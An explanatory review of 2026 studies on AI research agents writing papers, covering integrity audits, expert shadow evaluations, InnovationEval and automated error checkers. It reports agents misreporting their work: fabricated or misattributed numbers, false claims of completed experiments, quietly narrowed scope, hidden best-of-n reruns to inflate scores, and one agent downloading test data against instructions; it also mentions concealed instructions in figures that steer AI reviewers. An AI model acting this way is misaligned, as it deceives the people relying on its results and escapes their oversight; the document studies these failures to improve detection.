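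Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out why agents failed despite having ample time. In 58, the agent accepted a weak check of its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but documented the problem or settled for a worse solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the project without permission.

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to all the data. The method also did worse on all three materials used to test whether it generalized. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent made these failures the focus of its paper. That was good reporting, but the agent had not produced a better method.

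### Real numbers in the wrong place

The judge's verdicts don't show how the wrong numbers arose, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. The other 53 are the unsupported numbers mentioned in the first section, and most of them were misattributed. The sample had a larger share of easily traceable numbers than a typical paper does. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

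In one case, an agent reported an error of 0.144 for a control, a version of the model that received raw inputs. The agent's files list a mean error of 0.1437, but for a different version, which first passed the inputs through a learned encoder. Anyone who used the 0.144 to judge how much an encoder helps would therefore have mistaken a result with an encoder for the result without one.

A search of the files would not catch this mistake, because it has to allow for rounding and so accepts any value within half a unit of the last reported digit. Here the difference is |0.1437 − 0.144| = 0.0003, below the limit of 0.0005. In the labeled samples, such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. The files hold so many values that it also found a match for 88% of numbers that the researchers deliberately altered.

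Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares descriptions. Let *C* be the set of words around a number in the paper, and *E* the set of words that label a matching value in the files. The checker calculates

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Suppose the sentence contributes eight words and the file label five. If they share four, they have nine distinct words between them, and the score is 4/√(9 × 8) = 0.47. If they share only one, the score is 1/√(12 × 8) = 0.10, which is below the required 0.12.

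The checker then repeats the calculation for up to ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the last digits changed. It certifies the number only if the true value scores higher than every decoy. This guards against coincidental matches in files full of similar values.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under a label with almost the same words, so the match scored 0.38 and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was to a training setting and scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

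Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. But it certifies only about 23% of results. On papers the researchers had set aside for testing, an estimated 57% of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable. Uncertified numbers are therefore worth checking, but the lack of certification is no evidence that they are wrong. Even a certified number can come from a badly designed experiment, because the checker confirms only where the number came from.

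The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labelers, recognized more of the traceable numbers than the checker did (95%), but it also accepted more of the unsupported ones (19 of 53, compared with seven for the checker). In the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the model and the checker accepted were traceable.

On 99 of the papers, the checker certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret this gap as a difference in how traceable the agents' numbers are, but some of it probably reflects how easily the checker can read their files. To certify 76% of an agent's numbers at 92% precision, the checker must recognize at least 70% of the correct ones, yet it recognized only about a third of the correct numbers in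 the labeled samples.

Claude Opus 5.5's results are the most puzzling. The judge rated its integrity almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge makes only two or three checks of this kind per paper, so it may have checked correct headline results and missed problems elsewhere. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers. Some were correct but appeared in sentences with many other numbers, and others the agent had computed while writing and never saved.

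Misattribution is easier to prevent than invention. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that most misattributions would disappear if agents inserted numbers into their papers directly from labeled result files instead of retyping them. This change would not fix false claims about the work itself, which their count leaves out because it covers only numbers. The judge found false claims of completed work in half of all the papers. Some of these are small discrepancies, such as claiming ten seeds when the agent ran nine, but they are still fabrication because they report an experiment that never happened.

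### How much depends on strictness and the judge

The strict pass rule explains only part of the 84% failure rate in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. If papers had to pass only 90% of the integrity items, 31 would pass instead of 21, and the failure rate would fall to 77%. This looser rule is still demanding, because a typical paper could fail only one item. But the strictness of the rules doesn't explain the results of six agents, which had no passing papers under either rule and failed between a third and almost half of their individual items.

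The choice of judge matters more. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 papers, it passed twice as many as the official judge. The two disagreed on eight papers, and Opus 5.5 was more lenient on seven. Random variation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the official judge graded each paper in the benchmark four times and its integrity verdict varied for only 11 of the 135. Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't have experts settle the disagreements, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate.

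Each judge might also favor models from its own developer. Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but the difference between developers was not statistically significant in this small sample. Both judges found the fewest problems in OpenAI's papers, so favoritism by the official judge is unlikely to be the main reason for OpenAI's lead.

Lee and colleagues also compared the official judge with the scientists who had set the problems. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had achieved its aim, and with 64% of their judgments on overall quality and impact. Among the major weaknesses that the scientists raised and its checklists covered, it agreed with 83%. The scientists judged the papers without tracing numbers through files, so their agreement supports the sufficiency verdicts more than the integrity verdicts, on which the two AI judges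 differed.

Some developers build auditing into their systems. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a research system that passed an audit that involved rerunning the code to confirm the scores, checking compliance with the task's rules, looking for nonexistent references, and comparing the described method with the code. Without the agents that refine its work, the system sometimes failed the audit. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a separate auditing tool that both reads and runs the code. Running the code can expose a reported score that matches the logs but can't be reproduced.

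The audits differ most in how often they found made-up results. Chen and colleagues found synthetic or placeholder results in eight of ten cases in 2025, whereas Lee and colleagues' judge found hard-coded results in two of 135 papers in 2026. The definitions and tasks differ, so these figures don't measure a trend. But the older agent invented data when its experiments wouldn't run, and newer agents get their code to run far more often. They therefore have less reason to make numbers up, though having more real results also gives them more chances to report the wrong one.

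## Open research questions graded by experts

A paper can match its files in every detail and still be poor research. Audits are good at finding errors of execution, where an agent does something other than what it planned or reported, such as running a buggy program or citing the wrong number. In an error of judgment, the agent makes a bad choice and carries it out correctly, such as testing a promising idea on data that could never show whether the idea works. The code runs and the numbers match the logs, so only someone who knows the subject is likely to notice the problem.

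Two studies in 2026 tested agents' judgment by giving them real research questions that people had already answered, but not the answers. In one, the people who had answered the question graded the agent's paper. In the other, researchers measured how much of an improvement made by humans the agent could match with its own method.

### Two papers, two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues use a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent tries to answer the main question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem. The agents in this study largely had to decide for themselves what would settle the question, whereas Lee and colleagues had told theirs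 in advance what a successful paper must contain.

The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a "trait space" and control it by changing the model's weights. The second was how to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the data they were trained on. The alarm must sound when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

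Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits and full web access. The researchers added the sixth day because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "weak reject". The researchers also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for more readable rewrites.

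| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except the scaffold bug. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions before the runs had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, one agent found the cause and repaired them. Subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for part of the work, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

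The reviewers also praised the agents' literature reviews, and said the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. They were interested in a minor finding by one agent, that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly in general. Other researchers had shown that training on a narrow set of harmful answers can have this effect.

### How the projects failed

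Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs. The first was poor judgment about what counts as convincing research. The personality agent picked five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words from a list. A model could score as cheerful just by repeating cheerful words from its training text. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the measure "weak and potentially circular". He also noted that the results did not extend when the agent went from five traits to ten.

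The agents were also uncreative when an experiment went badly. They usually kept the project and claimed less, instead of designing a stronger test or reframing the question. After a fair comparison with a rival technique overturned the personality paper's main claim, the paper was left mostly with a claim about measurement. Africa noted that each time the agent gave up an idea, it moved on to a smaller and duller one. During the extra day, the agent did try one new method in a nine-hour test, but the method failed, and the agent recorded this and finished.

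Both agents also failed to abandon their approach and start again. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never resumed the search. Instead, it argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat one that ignored them. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. He agreed that the signals the agent tried don't work, so the experiments were probably right even though they didn't support the conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their instructions may have contributed, because they required the agent to produce a paper and didn't let it report that it had no answer.

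The alarm paper did offer a working alternative that used only the model's predictions. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.60 on real changes. Nguyen also judged the method to be either an existing one or part of one.

The fourth failure was poor use of time and money. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It spent just over a third of its model credits, and the alarm agent spent about 40%. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

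Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its single paid credit for the strongest review tool. These execution errors are probably the easiest to fix, since a simple program can count pages or check whether an agent has used a tool, while no comparable program can detect that an agent gave up on an idea too early.

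### Caveats in place of corrections

Each agent could send drafts to three outside AI review tools and to a reviewing subagent, which saw only the finished PDF and the conference's review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance. The alarm agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". The final reviews contained many of the experts' main criticisms.

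| Expert's criticism | The agent's own final review |
|---|---|
| The agent picked convenient traits | "the friendliest possible case" |
| The word-count measure is circular | "how does a fixed lexicon measure verbosity rather than topic?" |
| The writing is dense and evasive | "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" |
| A few failed signals don't show that none would work | "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage" |
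| The alarm paper adds little that is new | "largely confirms an existing prior" |

The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Nguyen praised the alarm paper's honesty and said it sometimes overstated its limitations, but he still gave it the lowest possible score. Caveats can make a paper's claims accurate, but this one still lacked the experiment it needed.

Part of the problem was that the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The verdicts were also too mild, since "weak reject" suggests that more polishing might save the paper. The most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Zhang and colleagues had warned against relying on that tool alone.

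If AI reviewers can recognize bad research, developers might use their verdicts to train agents to do better research. We can't tell from these two papers whether that would work, because both deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A proper test would also include good papers.

### How much two papers can show

If an agent would succeed on a share *q* of such questions, the probability that it fails on two of them is (1 − *q*)². An agent with a 50% success rate would fail both a quarter of the time. Two failures are less than 5% likely only if the success rate is above about 78%, so the two scores alone rule out very little.

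The logs are better evidence, because the same failures also appeared in two earlier pilot runs in which Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning. But reading logs also takes judgment, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Kirgis and colleagues say they may have noticed failures that fit their expectations more readily than ones that didn't. They included collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or were unable to abandon an early belief.

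The graders also had reasons to be biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they were coauthors of the study, and each had already answered the question in his own way. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A critic could take this as a preference for his own approach. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released the reviews so that others can judge. The reviewing subagent had no rival paper to defend and pointed out many of the same faults, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though it may have lowered the scores somewhat.

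Some experts also object that a scaffold with tighter controls would solve part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of Nature's news story *AI isn’t ready to research itself* (2026). Before the runs, most of the study's own collaborators had also said that a better scaffold might rescue a failed attempt. Kapoor's team replied that it was still improving the scaffold and running tests.

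After the pilots, an attempt to have Claude Fable 5 improve the scaffold had little success. Fable made broad changes based on a single example, much the same mistake the research agents made.

Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. Whenever the agent stopped early, a second copy of Sol reviewed the paper and sent the agent back to work. Sol found and used a dataset with real changes, a clear improvement. But it still ran experiments too small to support a conclusion, made no new contribution, and submitted badly formatted figures with no appendices. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite direction, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went to trying out ideas, and only a few hundred dollars were left when it began to write.

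This makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was solely to blame. However, the two published expert reviews cover only the Opus papers, so the comparison depends on the researchers' own reading of Sol's run. The researchers also put less work into adapting Codex than into adapting OpenClaw.

### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval replaces the expert's verdict with a measurement. An agent has to invent a training method, and the researchers compare the method's gain with that of a human method the agent has never seen. The first version used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as the human method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026).

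SDPO addresses a weakness in how language models learn from tasks with checkable answers. In GRPO, a standard method, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program scores each attempt. An attempt's credit is its score minus the group's average, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt gets the same credit. The credit therefore doesn't identify which part of a failed answer was wrong. If all the attempts fail, they all score zero, so each one's credit is also zero and the model learns nothing.

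SDPO uses the model as its own teacher. After an attempt, the model sees feedback, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. It then recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. The credit for a token is

credit = log [ P(token | question, feedback) / P(token | question) ]

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens in the answer.

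In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a model is asked for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model wrote a range ending at *n* + 1, which in Python includes *n*. The feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of the "+ 1" from 0.8 to 0.08. The "+ 1" then gets a credit of log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to write it. A token whose probability stays the same gets a credit of zero.

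With one of the models tested, SDPO solved 48.8% of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

Owen and Bye asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to beat a strong existing method, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They scored each model's gain over that method as a percentage of SDPO's gain. By a generous count, Sol scored 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, Sol's score fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

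Compute was probably not the main limit. Some of Hübotter and colleagues' training runs took about 24 GPU-hours each, so 3,000 GPU-hours on similar chips would be enough for about 125 such runs. The comparison is still hard on the agents, because SDPO is a published success and human ideas that fail often never become papers. A typical research team with the same budget might also have fallen well short.

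### How repeated runs create a gain from nothing

Both agents also reported better results than their methods justified. When they couldn't find a real improvement, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the metrics, while Sol left them out of its write-up.

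An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the existing method scores 60.0 on average, and the agent's new method does nothing, so it also averages 60.0. Each training run lands about a point higher or lower by luck. The agent trains ten models with its method and gets these scores:

59.6, 60.4, 58.9, 61.1, 59.9, 60.7, 58.5, 61.6, 60.1, 59.2

Their average is 60.0, but the agent reports 61.6, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. If the human method really raises the score by 4 points, the agent seems to have achieved 40% of that gain with a method that has no effect.

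This result doesn't take unusual luck. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *n* runs is on average

best = μ + c × σ

where *c* is 0 for one run, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With ten runs, the chance that at least one beats the true average is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. More computing power therefore lets an agent create a larger false gain, although each extra run adds less than the one before.

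The model that scored 61.6 may be a little better than the other nine, and someone who only wants a good model could reasonably use it. But the new method didn't make it better. If the agent trains ten more models with new random seeds, their average should be about 60. The agent could also run the existing method ten times and compare the two best scores, which would be equal on average. Reporting the 61.6 as "the best of ten runs" would at least let readers discount it.

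In the transcripts, both agents recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Owen and Bye think this was probably specification gaming, but leave open whether it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. In their write-ups, the agents also described the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Few of these statements were directly untrue, but a reader would have had to check the experiments to learn how little the methods achieved.

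In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues saw no significant specification gaming, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Sol was tested in both studies. On the alarm project it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result, but in InnovationEval it hid its reruns. This may be because the task in InnovationEval was to raise a score, whereas a research paper can report a failure. With one run of each kind, that explanation is only a guess, but the difference suggests that a model's honesty on one research task is weak evidence about its honesty on another.

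### Agents that already knew the answer

By the time Owen and Bye finished their report, companies had released newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Testing these models could still show whether they could make the method work, but not whether they would have invented it.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Owen and Bye also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result.

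Knowing the right idea was therefore not enough. Hübotter and colleagues report that SDPO became much more stable with two adjustments, one of which keeps the teacher from changing too quickly. An agent that leaves out such details may see a good method fail. This could explain Fable 5.1's negative experiments, but the published summary doesn't give their cause. If so, an error of execution led to an error of judgment, because the agent blamed the method for a failure caused by its own implementation.

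InnovationEval has tested only one target method, and Owen and Bye describe the results as early. They plan to expand and repeat the test, and they say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. Fable 5's low score may understate what Anthropic can do. Kirgis and colleagues left the model out of their own main runs because, they say, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

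Most of these models are no longer the best available, and time horizons on tasks that a program can score are now doubling in less than four months. A newer test suggests that the gap has not closed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 17, 2026 report in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Those tasks did not involve developing a new training method or writing a conference paper, so the results are only indirect evidence. Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic has already released successors to both.

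## Experiments on catching the errors

A silent error does less harm if someone finds it before others rely on the result. Researchers have tested people, language models and simple programs as checkers, often by planting errors in papers and counting how many each checker finds. The best AI checkers now find nearly all planted errors of some kinds at a low price. They do much worse when they see only the text of a paper, and some of the errors they report aren't real.

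### Recall and precision

A checker's recall is the share of real errors that it finds, and its precision is the share of its findings that are real errors. Suppose an agent's papers make 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrong. A checker flags 220 claims, 180 of them wrong. Its recall is 180/200, or 90%, and its precision is 180/220, or 82%. The 20 wrong claims it missed remain silent errors. The 40 false alarms take time to investigate, and if nobody investigates them, they lead people to discard sound results.

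Precision also depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose a better agent gets only 20 of its 1,000 claims wrong. The same checker still catches 90% of the wrong claims and still flags 5% of the correct ones, so it now flags 18 wrong claims and 49 correct ones. Its precision has fallen to 27%, although the checker hasn't changed. In general,

precision = r × e / (r × e + f × (1 − e))

where *e* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of correct claims that the checker flags. As agents improve, false alarms will therefore make up more of a checker's findings unless the checker improves too. For the same reason, precision on a test full of planted errors will usually be higher than precision on ordinary papers.

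Some studies combine the two measures in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The checker scores 0.86 on the first agent's papers and 0.41 on the second's.

### Finding planted errors

AI checkers have improved fastest on a benchmark in economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) study AI-written policy evaluations, which estimate the effect of a tax, subsidy or law from data. They listed types of error in the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED) and measured what share of planted errors each AI checker found. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About 18 months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found 99%.

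The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20% recall fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. Groups of mostly open-weight models were especially good value.

The 99% recall was measured on papers with one planted error each. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as papers by research agents often do. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the average paper failed between three and four integrity checks. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on a different model, GPT-5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the precision of the model with 99% recall is unknown. This matters because a checker can raise its recall by flagging more of everything, including correct work. The checkers' confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a person could skip the review.

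The papers are also not about machine learning. A checker can usually rerun a regression on public data in minutes, but repeating a training run may take days on expensive chips. Results on CRED may therefore overstate how well checkers would catch errors in machine learning papers when those errors appear only after someone retrains the model.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, which have already escaped the people who wrote and reviewed the paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 91 real errors in 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. In 2025, no model found more than about 21% of them. Those models are long outdated, but SPOT is still a more realistic test than one that uses planted errors.

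A checker's access to records can matter as much as its ability. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from each of three research agents that had trained classifiers for variable stars. They falsified half of the claims by inflating numbers, deleting caveats or misstating methods, then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. The model scored an F1 of 0.965 when it had the full records of their own agent, DiscoveryAgent, but only 0.268 when it had just the report. Flagging every claim as false would have scored 0.67, so the model must have missed most of the false claims when it lacked the records.

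The records also have to be well organized. The same model did worse with the records of the other two agents, which were complete enough but harder to search. Only three of six audits noticed that a data coverage figure in one report had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the summary only pointed to the file with the true value. None of three audits noticed the deletion of a warning that an agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model.

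### People with and without an AI auditor

People find this work hard without help. In *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, University of Washington researchers asked specialists with PhD-level training to verify claims from AI-generated research reports in their own fields. On a hidden set of claims with known answers, the specialists were right 60.8% of the time. The researchers attribute the errors to the difficulty of the task rather than a lack of expertise, since checking one claim can mean reading several long documents closely.

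Queen and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor helps reviewers find errors. They planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations, leaving out any that were obvious or nearly impossible to find. Eight reviewers each had an hour to look for errors. Four had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the full records of the agent that wrote the paper, and an AI auditor that could search those records and answer questions.

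| Result | Paper and code, no AI | With audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The reviewers with the audit agent found 14 times as many planted errors, but with four people in each group the true ratio could be very different. The other group had no AI help, so the experiment doesn't show whether the audit agent would beat an ordinary coding agent, which many reviewers could now use to check the code. Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found only about a tenth of the planted errors in the hour.

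The last row of the table doesn't measure precision, because an AI-written paper probably has errors of its own. But some findings were false alarms. In one session, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the finding after the reviewer pointed to a figure that explained it.

The audit agent also found a serious error that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for the protein task, against its instructions. The audit agent traced some saved predictions to that download and identified the round of work in which it happened. The researchers restored the project to its state at the end of round 5, blocked the source and continued from there. Without a saved copy of each stage, they might have had to discard the whole run.

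### Reading a paper and running its code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues posted in November 2026, reports the largest test of agents as reviewers. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

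In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees. Its referees saw only the text. They caught a known flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The referees' recall was 69% and their precision was 52%. Objecting to every draft would have given 100% recall and 50% precision, because half of the 32 drafts had the flaw.

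Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because their credit had run out, the editor looked at the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

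After the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the saved data to find out which ones overturned the headline conclusion. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 did, compared with 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees' labels were therefore informative, but a person who acted on every major criticism and ignored every minor one would have been wrong about 103 of the 276.

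Reviewers that see only text are also easier to manipulate. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, points to published figures with concealed instructions that can steer AI reviewers. Even without deception, agents can share blind spots because so many run on the same few models. When they do, a second agent's approval is weaker evidence.

### Checks built into the work

A program can also stop a false claim before it reaches a report. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, built a system that blocks any claim that lacks a supporting record. Before a task starts, the agent must name the run record, files and measurements that would prove success, and the system rejects missing or placeholder entries. After the run, a program looks up the record and checks that the run finished and that every promised file exists. It can also check whether the run reached a required score.

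Chen tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on eight small tasks, such as loading a set of images or training a model on them. When the agent had only instructions to reflect on and criticize its own work, it claimed success on all eight tasks, but the program could verify none of them. With only the check after the run, two of the eight still failed verification. With both checks, seven passed, and the system blocked the eighth before it started because the task's success criteria were malformed. The checks added about 8% to the running time.

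The first result doesn't prove that the agent did nothing, because that version of the system didn't require it to save any evidence. The final result of no false claims is partly true by definition, because EviBound counts a claim as true when it passes EviBound's own checks. Chen's sample contract accepts any loss between 0 and 5, so in the optimizer example that check would pass both the real average of 3.00 and a misattributed 2.94. A program that traces each number to its source, like the one Alfaqeeh and colleagues built, checks for errors that EviBound lets through.

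### Errors in human papers

Human papers also contain many errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong equations, in papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. The Chinese news article *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas. About 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 24% of the ICLR papers had at least one mistake that might affect how a reader interprets the results.

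About 83% of the mistakes the checker flagged were real, and it missed about 40% of real mistakes. If those rates hold across the whole sample, the average of 4.7 flagged mistakes per paper implies about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60 = 6.5 real ones. The average number of flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. These figures can't be compared directly with the 84% of agents' papers that failed Lee and colleagues' integrity checks, because their judge compared each paper with its code and logs. But they show that papers usually contain errors, whether people or agents wrote them.

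Attempts to reproduce published results often fail too. 程 reports that in July 2026 a US company used agents to audit all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. One paper's main selling point was training just 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% were trained in the released model. Another included a table that no script in its released code could produce. Auditors would count both as mismatches if an agent had written the papers.

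But a failed reproduction is weak evidence of an error. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers before a conference published them. The papers' authors had declared in advance what their code could reproduce and what stood in the way, such as private data or very long running times. The check failed for 85 of the results, but only 17 of those needed a clarification or repair. Three of the 48 results that passed also needed one. If failed checks had been used to flag results that needed a clarification or repair, they would have had a recall of 85% (17 of 20) and a precision of 20% (17 of 85).

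That calculation relies on the audit's own judgment being correct, but human reviewers approved every request that went to authors. They sent 20 requests about ten papers and closed all of them after the authors replied with new code, missing materials or explanations. In some cases, nobody had fully reproduced the result when the request was closed.

Human reviewers are inconsistent when they judge quality rather than look for specific errors. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%). With an acceptance rate of about 22.5%, committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%. More than half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. A larger repeat in 2021 gave similar results.

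### False alarms

A checker with low precision can create more work than it saves. In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of these were the AI's own errors, which human experts had spotted quickly. The post said the project had audited 50,000 papers, but most had only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and chatbot text, and that screening found very little. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that the model examined in detail.

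Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at some of the findings. The first on the list disputed a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The AI's proposed correction was barely readable and relied heavily on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey examined only a few papers he already knew, so his review doesn't show what fraction of the whole list is correct. Still, the project published hundreds of accusations before experts checked them, and people then had to spend time correcting the AI.

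Some false alarms come from simple mistakes in the checking. Dong and colleagues mention a project to reproduce ICML papers in which the organizers had to withdraw a claim that a result was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Checks can also wrongly appear to succeed. In a social science benchmark that Dong and colleagues cite, agents sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper when missing materials made a reproduction impossible.

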